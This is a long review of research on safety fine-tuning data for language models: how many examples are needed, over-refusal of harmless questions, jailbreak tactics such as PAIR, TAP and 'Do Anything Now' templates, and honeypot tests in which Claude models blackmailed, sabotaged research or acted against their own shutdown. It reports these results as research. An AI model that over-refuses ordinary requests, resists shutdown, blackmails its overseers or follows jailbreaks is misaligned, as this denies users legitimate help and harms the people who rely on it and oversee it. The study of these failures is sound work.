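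The paper's evidence was mostly about helpfulness. Only 13 of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. On 30 sensitive test prompts, the model responded safely to 80%, including 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. With only ten such prompts, the 95% interval for the safe-response rate runs from 31% to 83%. The model did worse when the intent was only implied. One user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog and asked what would "look natural". The model recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

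In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how safety changes with the number of safety examples. They added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned two LLaMA models and a Falcon model, of 7 to 13 billion parameters. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the safe answers, most of which were refusals. Without safety examples, the 7B LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall with the first 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 examples, only 2% to 5% of the training mix, were enough to reduce them substantially. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

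Adding more safety examples made models worse at answering harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Bianchi and colleagues used 50 such questions from an early version of XSTest, and the model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious answers to more than half of them. They suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind. They did not test jailbreaks, so their results don't show how the number of safety examples affects resistance to unseen attacks.

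The training worked less well when requests were phrased even slightly differently. Models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house," more often than models trained on instructions did. A few hundred examples were therefore enough for plain requests phrased like the training data, but this doesn't show that they make a model safe in general.

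### Over-refusal as the data grows

Kim and Kim sampled safety examples from the same dataset and varied their number and the form of the answer. The forms included a bare refusal and an explanation of the reasons against the request with no refusal phrase. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned from its base version, complied with plain harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and with the harmless questions in XSTest.

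| Safety examples | Harmful, bare refusals | Harmless, bare refusals | Harmful, reasons only | Harmless, reasons only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3% | 48% | 2% | 71% |
| 512 | 0% | 32% | 2% | 75% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 24% | 3% | 71% |
| 2,048 | 1% | 16% | 2% | 70% |

As the number of bare refusals rose to 2,048, the share of harmless questions the model answered fell from about half to a sixth. A developer who measured only responses to harmful requests would miss this, because both curves for those requests were flat from the start.

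Training on reasons clearly stopped this decline only for Llama. With bare refusals, compliance with harmless questions fell by 15 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 10 for Gemma 2 9B and 11 for Qwen2.5 7B. With reasons only, it fell by 7, 8 and 11 points. Still, at every dataset size, all the models answered more harmless questions when trained on reasons than when trained on bare refusals.

The over-refusal rates are also higher than they would be under a looser standard, because the judge counted any answer to a harmless question that included a disclaimer as a refusal. The share of safety examples may also have risen along with their number. The main experiment mixed 256 safety examples with 1,024 ordinary ones, so if the amount of ordinary data stayed the same, the safety share rose from 20% to 67%. A developer who adds ordinary conversations in proportion might see less over-refusal.

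### Recent results with 500 or 1,000 examples

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) put most of their effort into choosing examples. They collected 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, then wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each, with the relevant safety policy in its prompt. GPT-4o graded the results on three criteria, and 2,368 got full marks on all three. The researchers then removed examples from over-represented sources and types of harm until 1,000 remained.

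They fine-tuned five reasoning models on this set for five passes through the data. The table gives the share of safe answers before and after fine-tuning, on plain harmful requests (the StrongREJECT benchmark) and on jailbreaks (WildJailbreak).

| Model | Plain requests, before | Plain requests, after | Jailbreaks, before | Jailbreaks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 18% | 93% | 53% | 85% |
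| Qwen 7B | 36% | 99% | 50% | 88% |
| Llama 8B | 59% | 100% | 53% | 93% |
| Qwen 14B | 68% | 100% | 60% | 93% |
| Qwen 32B | 74% | 100% | 58% | 94% |

Average scores in mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell by 1 to 3 points for the first four models and rose slightly for the largest. (The same examples helped the three smallest models less once the researchers had removed the reasoning.)

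Training on 1,000 examples of harmful requests alone was not enough to keep two of the fine-tuned models from refusing many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On average, they avoided over-refusal on only 68.9% of the XSTest questions. Adding 915 harmless requests modelled on the harmful ones raised that average to 78.1%, but lowered average safety from 94.0% to 90.3%.

The paper tests size most directly on a different dataset, SafeChain, which also contains reasoning. Going from 1,000 random SafeChain examples to all 40,000 raised average safety from 66% to 71% for the 1.5B model and from 67% to 71% for the 7B model. With 1,000 STAR-1 examples, the same models reached 90% and 93%. The two datasets differ in their prompts, reasoning and filtering, so this gap has no single cause. Filtering explains part of it, since 1,000 lower-graded STAR-1 examples gave only 76% and 84%. Training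 on 1,000 examples takes little compute, but Wang, Tu and colleagues had to generate and grade about 41,000 answers to find their best 1,000.

Cao and colleagues varied the size of a single dataset, the 80,426 examples described earlier. Their method, Answer-Then-Check, trains a model to summarise the answer it would give, check that summary against safety policies, and only then reply to the user. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on random subsets of 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 examples, and report that 500 examples gave results comparable to the full set.

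The difference in training was smaller than 500 against 80,000 suggests. Training ran for 15 epochs on the subsets and two on the full set, so the model trained on 500 examples processed 7,500 in total, counting repeats, or about a twentieth of the full run. Two of the three attacks in the size experiment also relied on methods used to build the training data. A random 500 examples would include about 21 harmful requests from one of these methods, PAIR, and about 25 from the other, a persuasion method. The third attack, which nests the request inside layers of fiction, was not on the list of methods used to build the data.

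The size experiment also left out attacks that adapt to the model under test, for lack of time, though these were among the hardest. The model trained on the full dataset gave safe answers to 98% of the nested-fiction prompts but only 72% of the prompts that PAIR had optimised against it. The experiment therefore cannot show whether 500 examples would work as well as the full dataset against these attacks, which would be more useful for a developer to know.

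### Guard models and repeated training

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) studied guard models, which label requests and responses as harmful or harmless. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before labeling and measured its F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and drops when the model misses harmful content or flags harmless content.

| Training examples | Epochs | Average F1 |
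|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.774 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.746 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.780 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.828 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.840 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.828 |
| Full dataset | 5 | 0.841 |

Sreedhar and colleagues emphasise that 500 fixed examples came within 3% of the full dataset. The model with no such training was already within 8%, which makes the 500 examples look more effective than they were. They delivered about four fifths of the possible gain.

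The 500 examples improved the classifier only when training repeated them many times. After five epochs, the classifier was slightly worse than before training. Fifty epochs on 500 examples scored 0.828, and five epochs on 5,000 examples scored 0.840. Both runs processed 25,000 examples in total, so for this task, most of the apparent benefit of having ten times as many examples came from longer training. Because comparing dataset sizes at a fixed number of epochs also changes the length of training, developers should also run a comparison with the number of training steps held constant.

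F1 also varied with the choice of subset. The researchers trained on four random subsets at each size in the five-epoch curve. The standard deviation of F1 was 0.016 for subsets of 500 and 0.005 for subsets of 5,000, so testing only one subset of 500 could make a small dataset look adequate by chance.

These results concern classifiers, not assistants. A guard model gets a list of harmful categories in its prompt and a question about whether the text fits any of them. An assistant gets only the user's request, often worded to hide its purpose, and must notice the harm without being asked, then write a suitable answer. High labelling accuracy is at best evidence that the underlying model can recognise harm when prompted to look for it.

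### Whether the model already had the principle

If a few hundred examples are enough, fine-tuning may only activate a principle the model already had. One result from Bianchi and colleagues fits this view. Even the model fine-tuned without safety examples gave a safe answer when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but it complied when instructed to write an argument for the same claim. The model could evidently produce the right judgement, so training may only have had to connect that judgement to instructions.

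The rival explanation is that a uniform refusal is easy to fit. When hundreds of training answers say nearly the same thing, the model has little to learn beyond when to give that answer, and the keyword shortcut is enough for that. Both explanations predict few harmful answers to plain requests after 256 examples, so that finding, by far the most common in this literature, is not evidence for one over the other.

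Results on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones are more informative. If the refusal examples had switched on an existing understanding of harm, there is no obvious reason why using eight times as many would make Llama refuse most of these questions. The results for bare refusals in Kim and Kim therefore look more like a shortcut. The results for reasons only are more compatible with an existing principle, though the decline in Qwen is a reason not to read too much into them.

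Another complication is that Cao and colleagues, like Sreedhar and colleagues, started with models that their developers had already tuned as assistants. The largest model in the STAR-1 experiments answered 74% of plain harmful requests safely before the extra training. A small dataset may therefore have revived or extended earlier safety training. That would be useful to a developer with a similar model, but it would not show that pretraining had supplied the principle.

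To separate the two explanations, researchers could train one copy of a base model on 250 uniform refusals about weapons, drugs and hacking, mixed with ordinary conversations. They could train a second copy on 250 equally uniform refusals that follow an arbitrary rule, such as declining all requests about birds, boats and baking. They would then test the first copy on kinds of harm absent from its training, such as fraud against the elderly, and pair each harmful request with a harmless one in nearly the same words.

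Suppose the first copy refuses the new harmful requests and answers their harmless counterparts, while the second learns its arbitrary rule just as quickly but applies it only to the three topics. The best explanation would be that the base model already had a general concept of harm and the refusals drew on it. If the first copy instead refuses both requests in each pair, it has learned a shortcut, and if it answers both, it has learned only a narrow rule. The speed of learning on the original topics would not distinguish these cases, because the arbitrary rule would be learned as fast.

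### Examples, tokens and situations

The number of examples can also greatly overstate how much a dataset covers. When Wang, Tu and colleagues removed duplicates and near-duplicates from their half a million harmful instructions, fewer than one in ten remained.

Token counts measure training compute better than example counts, and they allow comparisons between short chats and long documents. The 1,000 examples in LIMA came to about 750,000 tokens, whereas 1,000 one-sentence refusals might come to about 20,000. But more tokens do not necessarily teach more. When Sreedhar and colleagues shortened their reasoning traces from about 300 tokens to about 15, F1 on the standard benchmarks stayed at 0.841. On safety policies absent from the training data, it fell from 0.878 to 0.854, so the longer traces helped where the task was less familiar. Datasets of different sizes can also differ in content.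 Kutasov and colleagues compared 3 million tokens with 85 million, but the two datasets depict different situations. A count that is enough in one developer's pipeline may not be enough in another's, since earlier document training can reduce the number of demonstrations a model needs.

The number of distinct situations is harder to define, but it often matters most for unfamiliar requests. LIMA's original 1,000 examples contained no conversations with more than one exchange, and in ten test conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues added 30 conversations, and the retrained model failed on 1 of 46. When they trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as much data from a single question-and-answer site, its answers did not improve.

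## Which cases to include: variety and coverage

Zhou and colleagues improved LIMA by adding 30 conversations, a kind of example that its training data had lacked altogether. A developer who wants to teach a general disposition therefore has to look for features that the training examples share but future requests will lack.

Variety is how much the examples differ from one another, and coverage is how many of the situations that arise in real use they represent. A dataset can have plenty of variety and little coverage. For example, ten thousand refusals on hundreds of topics, each in reply to a single English question, vary a lot but cover almost nothing of what a model does when it runs a company's email account.

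### Six kinds of variety

A developer can vary at least six things separately. If one stays the same throughout the training data, a surface pattern that depends on it will fit every example.

| What could vary | Surface pattern that fits if it doesn't |
|---|---|
| Topic of harm | Refuse help with weapons, drugs and hacking, and help with any other harm |
| Attack tactic | Refuse harmful requests that come in plain words or a familiar disguise |
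| Language | Refuse in English |
| Conversation format | Refuse when the request is the only message and the system prompt is short or missing |
| Presence of tools | Refuse when no tools are available |
| Harmless contrast cases, present or absent | Refuse whatever shares the topic, wording or shape of the refused requests |

Contrast cases show the model where to stop refusing, whereas adding more topics, tactics and languages widens the range of requests it learns to refuse.

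A feature becomes a shortcut when it predicts the answer, however many values it takes. In the earlier worked example, a developer with 500 plain refusals added 300 refusals of role-play attacks. Suppose the data also contains 3,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. Every role-play prompt then leads to a refusal, compared with one in seven of the other prompts. Role play stops being a clue when

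$$P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{role play}) = P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{no role play})$$

An exact balance would take 1,800 harmless role-play prompts with helpful answers, though fewer may be enough in practice. Even with an exact balance, the model could learn a shortcut based on a combination of features, such as role play plus an alarming word.

Covering every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten topics, ten tactics, five languages, two formats, tools or no tools, and harmful or harmless requests make 4,000 combinations. It therefore matters whether training on some combinations carries over to others. The experiments below test this mainly for tactics, contrast cases and tools. None of them adds refusals in a new language, so they do not resolve the mixed results on languages described earlier.

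### Plain or disguised, harmful or harmless

The WildJailbreak prompts used in earlier experiments come from *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), which searched real chat logs for prompts that users had written to get around a chatbot's safeguards. With GPT-4's help, the paper extracted about 105,000 uses of jailbreak tactics and grouped them into about 5,700 clusters. Language models then rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. The dataset has 262,000 examples of four types: plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests that resemble them, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests in the form of a jailbreak.

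The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 ordinary instructions, with refusals removed, plus different parts of this dataset. The full mix had 50,000 examples of each type. The first three result columns in the table give the attack success rate (ASR). "Do Anything Now" is a family of jailbreak templates written by people and collected separately.

| Safety data | Plain requests | Disguised requests, same method | "Do Anything Now" templates | Harmless requests in jailbreak form, share refused |
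|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Disguised harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Disguised harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Plain and disguised harmful | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

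Training on plain requests did little against disguised ones, as the earlier jailbreak results would suggest. More surprisingly, a model that had learned to refuse disguised harmful requests still complied with 32.1% of plain ones, although the harm should be easier to see without the disguise. It also refused more than half of the harmless requests written in jailbreak form. Both results suggest that the model had learned, in part, to refuse prompts that looked like jailbreaks.

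Adding harmless examples to the disguised harmful requests also cut the ASR on the "Do Anything Now" templates from 44.3% to 16.0%, even though the added examples show the model complying. If every jailbreak-shaped prompt in the data leads to a refusal, the model can rely on the shape, which may not carry over to templates that look different. Once half of those prompts get helpful answers, the model has to base its decision on what the prompt asks for. This is some of the better evidence that contrast cases change the rule a model learns, as well as reducing over-refusal.

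It has weaknesses, though. The templates had circulated among chatbot users, so the mined tactics may include some of the same tricks. Each row appears to come from one trained model, and the smaller mixes presumably had fewer safety examples in total. The number of examples cannot explain the whole pattern, because training on disguised harmful requests alone worked far better against new disguised requests than training on plain harmful and plain harmless requests together.

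The dataset also had to be large. As few as 2,000 safety examples clearly improved the results, but the researchers needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 ordinary instructions, to exceed 95% on a combined measure of safe answers and appropriate compliance. In other studies, a few hundred examples had been enough for plain requests.

Contrast cases worked less well in a smaller experiment. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) started from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already had Meta's safety training. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 disguised harmful requests and kept the 2,388 requests that produced harmful answers some of the time. They then fine-tuned the model on the half that had produced harmful answers most often, using the model's own safe answers as demonstrations.

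| Training data | Disguised harmful requests (ASR) | Harmless requests in jailbreak form (refused) | Plain harmless requests (refused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Hardest half, harmful only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest half plus as many harmless | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half plus as many harmless | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts repaired only part of the damage here, but the same ratio left almost no over-refusal in the WildTeaming experiment. That experiment used about 40 times as many prompts of each type, included 300,000 ordinary instructions, and started from a base model. Any of these could explain the different results, so a developer cannot rely on the ratio and has to measure over-refusal.

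The hardest prompts also helped little in the mixed data. Compared with a random half, they lowered the attack success rate by about 3 points but raised refusals of harmless jailbreak-shaped prompts by 19 points. That looks more like added caution than a better ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

### Several sources of attacks

Training on more kinds of attack should help most against attacks that resemble them. Cao and colleagues tested this with their Answer-Then-Check method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 63,000 examples whose disguised requests all came from WildJailbreak, and compared it with the model trained on the full set of 80,000, which also included requests disguised using PAIR, persuasion and a method that mutates jailbreak templates. Two of the test attacks, TAP and ReNeLLM, were in neither training set. TAP uses a tree search to find a prompt that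 works on the target model, and ReNeLLM rewrites a request and nests it in another task.

| Attack and judge | One source (ASR) | Several sources (ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, Llama Guard | 26% | 14% |
| ReNeLLM, Llama Guard | 26% | 15% |
| TAP, HarmBench classifier | 21% | 10% |
| ReNeLLM, HarmBench classifier | 7% | 3% |

The added sources roughly halved the success of both attacks, and the two judges agreed on the direction of the change. But the larger dataset also had 27% more examples. Size alone probably doesn't explain the drop, since Cao and colleagues found that 500 examples did about as well as 80,000 on a different set of attacks. Testing a version with 63,000 examples drawn from all the sources would have shown whether size mattered.

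It is also unclear how unfamiliar the attacks were. TAP refines its prompts much as PAIR does, so the added PAIR examples may have given the model practice with very similar prompts. Both models already gave safe answers to 98% of the nested-fiction prompts, which left almost no room for variety to help.

Attacks with different names can use the same trick. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and recorded how Mistral 7B Instruct represented each one internally. Prompts from different families often lay close together on a two-dimensional plot, though such a plot can hide differences. The researchers concluded that a developer should choose examples that the model represents differently, regardless of how they are worded or classified.

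Their method, AutoSkill, reduces each representation to 25 numbers, which preserve 73% of the variation, and repeatedly adds the prompt farthest from those already chosen:

$$\text{next prompt} = \arg\max_{i \notin S}\; \min_{j \in S} \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert$$

Here *S* is the set chosen so far and *z* is a prompt's position. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 50 to 100 prompts chosen this way, or on the same number chosen at random, and kept the harmless data the same. They then counted explicit refusals on two sets of 2,000 adversarial prompts.

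AutoSkill produced more refusals in all 12 comparisons, but only by 5 to 37 out of 2,000, or at most 1.9 percentage points. With 100 training prompts, for example, the count on WildJailbreak was 498 against 461. In nine of the ten possible comparisons, a model trained on ten more random prompts refused at least as often as the AutoSkill model. Choosing prompts by internal features might still be worthwhile if they are expensive to write, but we cannot tell from refusal counts alone whether the model became better at recognising harm, because a slightly more cautious model would also refuse more often.

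Varying the failures that training corrects can have a larger effect. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) generated harmful answers and used them as negative examples in further safety training. Training on answers from ordinary sampling reduced the attack success rate from 75% to 36%, while training on answers from a method designed to produce more variety reduced it to 24%. A third method reduced it to 41%. The paper attributes the 24% result to wider coverage of distinct ways to fail.

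### Many versions of one attack

A developer who discovers a new jailbreak may have only one example of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model could generate more. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B one successful example of each of six attack strategies. The model summarised each strategy and then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of it, each making a different harmful request. The researchers used these imitations, along with ordinary user queries, to train a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the assistant.

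Across three assistants, the trained classifier cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on new examples of the same attacks and 93.6% on altered versions. The average rate fell from 12% without the imitations to about 1.3% with 1,000 per strategy. Peng and colleagues kept the training set the same size by repeating the available examples, so the gain came from greater variety rather than longer training. Few of the other experiments on variety have this control.

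The imitations varied the topic of harm but kept the same strategy. The altered test attacks also stayed within the six known strategies. One switched from a Caesar cipher to Morse code, and another from completing a Python script to completing a paragraph. The classifier's success on these attacks does not show that it could recognise a new strategy.

The method also changed only the classifier, not the assistant. A classifier that blocks every prompt in a certain template can be useful even if it has learned nothing about harm. An assistant trained this way might refuse harmless requests that use the template. Peng and colleagues measured over-refusal on ordinary conversations, which would rarely reveal that problem.

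### The gap between chat and tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues worded their matched prompts differently when tools were available, which left some doubt about whether the tools caused the unsafe calls. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used identical prompts with and without tools and still found substantially more violations with tools, even in cases where the model had refused in chat.

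Refusals learned in chat sometimes carry over to tool use. In the three usable cases from Nawal and colleagues, harmful tool use fell by 20 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 55 for Hermes-3 and 62 for Mistral Nemo 12B. These drops vary so much that they give a developer little basis for predicting the effect in another model.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail and sabotage that Anthropic found in its Claude 4 models to a gap in the safety training data. Nearly all of that data consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough when people used Anthropic's models mostly for chat. But the blackmail scenario gave the model a goal, access to company email and a threat of replacement. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated this as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do. Many of the AIs in that text come from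 science fiction and behave badly.

The bad behaviour had two other possible explanations. The safety training itself might have rewarded it, or it might have spread from training in other skills. In later experiments on a smaller model, reinforcement learning (RL) aimed at harmlessness improved behaviour, even in the baseline version. This is good evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second, because the RL run left out the environments that teach other skills.

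Kutasov and colleagues put Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where it could sabotage cancer research, and called the AI in the scenario either Claude or one of several randomly chosen names. The model misbehaved much more often under the other names, although it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, so developers may need to vary the AI's name as well.

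The name test is better evidence for a fallback than for the claim that missing tool data caused the problem, because it changed the name but not the tools. Pretraining text might also describe Claude as a well-behaved assistant, which would explain part of the difference.

Kutasov and colleagues tested coverage more directly in an RL experiment. They took the base model of Claude Sonnet 4, after some supervised fine-tuning, and trained it on harmful requests and jailbreaks covering many topics. Most of these had no system prompt or only a short one. In other versions of the training mix, they kept the user's messages the same but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts to some of the environments. Some of these system prompts described a situation that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request. The tools were never useful, and a human user was always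 present, so the model got no practice acting on its own.

Even so, it improved faster on honeypot tests, in which an AI acting for a user could reach its goal by unethical means. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect "small but significant" and show it as a difference between learning curves, without giving a single figure for the gain. In the introduction to their post, they say the added tools "substantially reduced" misbehaviour, but the comparison with the unaltered environments supports only the more modest description.

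The experiment also changed tools and system prompts together, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement. System prompts alone can have a large effect. In tests by Gupta, Saha and colleagues, a system prompt that encouraged tool use raised the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe calls from 25% to 49% for Mistral 7B, but lowered it from 37% to 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. Training one model with only the tool definitions and another with only the new system prompts would separate the two effects.

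### Whether variety teaches the principle

Most of these gains have two possible explanations. Varied data may lead a model to learn the general disposition because no simple surface pattern fits all the examples. Or the model may still learn surface patterns, but more of them, so that they cover more requests.

*Broadening the training set for alignment*, which compared forks, also illustrates this difference by picturing the training data as an island. The four-tined fork is in a lake, the six-tined one is in a bay, and the wooden one is far out at sea. Collecting more patterns can fill the lakes and perhaps some bays, but good behaviour far out at sea would suggest that the model had learned a principle.

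The clearest successes above were on cases similar to those used in training. TAP resembles PAIR, and the altered attacks in *Rapid Response* were variants of known ones. Two results offer weaker evidence of broader generalization. Harmless contrast cases improved resistance to separately collected jailbreaks, though the origin of those jailbreaks is in doubt. Unused tool definitions helped in scenarios where the model had to make a new kind of decision, but the effect was small.

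Some evidence from guard models suggests that training on more varied cases doesn't reliably teach a general principle. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) trained guard models on additional kinds of failure, such as jailbreaks, sycophancy and insecure code, and tested them on kinds left out of training. It compared a single model trained on all the other kinds with the combined detections of models each trained on one. If variety taught a general idea of misbehaviour, the single model should have caught more. It reliably did on some tests, including one on scheming, but on others the extra variety had little effect or made detection worse. The combined models have an advantage, since each has a chance to flag the same case. Results for guard models also may not hold for assistants.

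Training can improve behaviour even in settings it doesn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misbehaviour in honeypot tests by training on a small set of chats about users' ethical dilemmas, which involved no tools.

A better experiment would train separate models on one, two, four or eight families of attack, keeping the total number of examples the same. Researchers would then test each model on a family left out of its training and on harmless requests in the same form. They would also measure the distance from each test prompt to the nearest training example, perhaps with the internal representations that Kang and colleagues used. These would come from the starting model, so that training does not alter the scale.

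If the model trained on eight families does better overall, but no better than the others on prompts equally far from their nearest training example, then variety helped only by putting training examples closer to the test prompts. If it complies with harmful requests less often at the same distance, and still answers the harmless ones, the additional families taught it something that applies beyond them. Repeating the test on tasks with tools, after training only on chat, would show whether what it learned also applies to its actions.

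## Training on the failing situation or on a distant one

When a test exposes a failure, a developer can write similar scenarios and train the model on good responses to them, or keep such scenarios out of the training data and use different material that should teach the same lesson. Training on similar scenarios is the obvious choice, and it usually improves the score. It also spoils the test, because the model may now pass by recognising the type of scenario. The developer then needs a new test to find out whether anything else has changed.

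That drawback may be acceptable when the fault is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for a problem such as weakness to one specific jailbreak. The repair of past-tense attacks described earlier is an example. But the researchers saw the blackmail in Anthropic's tests as a symptom of a broader problem, so they compared the two approaches.

### Honeypots and advice

They measured the average rate of misbehaviour on three honeypot tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

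The researchers first used Claude to write tens of thousands of similar scenarios in which an AI could advance its goal by, for example, sabotaging a rival system or preventing its own shutdown. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the resulting transcripts in which a judge model found that the AI had resisted the temptation. Although these examples closely resembled the test, the rate fell only to 15%. Training on answers that also discussed the ethics worked far better.

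The distant data consisted of ordinary chats in which a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave thoughtful advice. The user faced the dilemma, while the model had no tools and nothing of its own at stake.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypot tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Synthetic honeypots, filtered for good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
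| Synthetic honeypots, answers that discuss the ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The advice data matched the best honeypot result with about 28 times fewer tokens. A developer who accepted a rate of 3% would cut tokens by a factor of ten. These figures cover only training length. The cost of making the data may have fallen by less, because Claude drafted each advice prompt, reviewed it, wrote an answer and then rewrote that answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution in view.

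The comparison is also complicated because the advice answers were rewritten and the honeypot answers were not. Without the rewriting, training on the advice data left misbehaviour at 19%, barely below the starting rate, so distance from the test did not produce the improvement by itself. A fairer comparison would give both datasets answers of the same quality.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice scored best overall on misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots. The honeypot training had nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the tests it imitated but did not reduce it on this assessment.

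### Why distant data gives stronger evidence

A good test score is evidence for a general disposition only to the extent that a surface pattern would have produced a worse one. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{disposition}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{pattern}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{disposition})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{pattern})}\times\frac{P(\text{disposition})}{P(\text{pattern})}$$

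Suppose a trained model is equally likely to have learned the disposition or only a surface pattern, and a model with the disposition would pass the test 95% of the time. After training on honeypots, a model with only a surface pattern might pass 90% of the time, because the test has the same features as the training data. A pass then raises the probability of a disposition from 50% to just 51%. After training on advice, a surface pattern such as "recommend honesty when a user describes a dilemma" would seldom apply to a test in which an AI reads company email. If it led to a pass 10% of the time, a pass would raise the probability of a disposition to 90%. The inputs are invented, but they illustrate the reason to train on distant data, which is that a pass is then much stronger evidence of a disposition.

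The advice data is less distant than it looks, though. Users in the chats were tempted to reach a legitimate goal by illegitimate means, and the AI faces the same temptation in a honeypot. The AI's role, the format and the tools differed, but the kind of decision was much the same. The experiment is therefore good evidence that what a model learns from giving advice can carry over to its own actions, but weaker evidence that it would carry over to a different kind of decision.

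Kutasov and colleagues also tried many versions of their datasets, presumably while tracking the honeypot scores. Choosing the best of many versions by a test score inflates that score somewhat, even if none of the data resembles the test. This is another reason to give weight to the separate audit.

Two models with nearly the same score on a honeypot test can behave very differently in other situations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included the synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero. Claude Opus 4.5, whose training did not include them, scored 0% on the same type of test. But in situations far from the training data, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5. This comparison doesn't establish that the honeypots caused the difference, because Opus 4.5 is a different class of model and Anthropic had also changed the documents, demonstrations and reinforcement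 learning used to train it.

### Ten failures tuned against public benchmarks

An August 2026 study seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents search for ways to improve scores on public safety benchmarks, and the improvements extended well beyond those benchmarks.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one failure at a time in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten failures included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance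 to a perfect result that the method had covered:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{new score}-\text{original score}}{1-\text{original score}}$$

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

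According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% of the gap. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced misbehaviour in nearly all comparisons under Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios and tries to draw out the failure over several turns of conversation with the model under test.

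Some unseen benchmarks were further than others from what the agents had optimised. For prompt injection, the agents optimised scores on text tasks, and the unseen benchmark tested a model with tools. For power-seeking, the unseen benchmark contained other games from a benchmark that the agents had been optimising.

The agents' methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that had human proposals. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure.

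### What the agents trained on

The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but could not see or train on their questions, and they could not copy answers from a stronger model. Of the 1,601 proposed methods, 94% used examples built from templates, 88% used public datasets and 74% used the model's own outputs. In 55%, the agents built matched pairs of examples that differ only in the feature that should decide the answer. The typical training set ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination. For seven of the ten failures, methods with more data scored no better.

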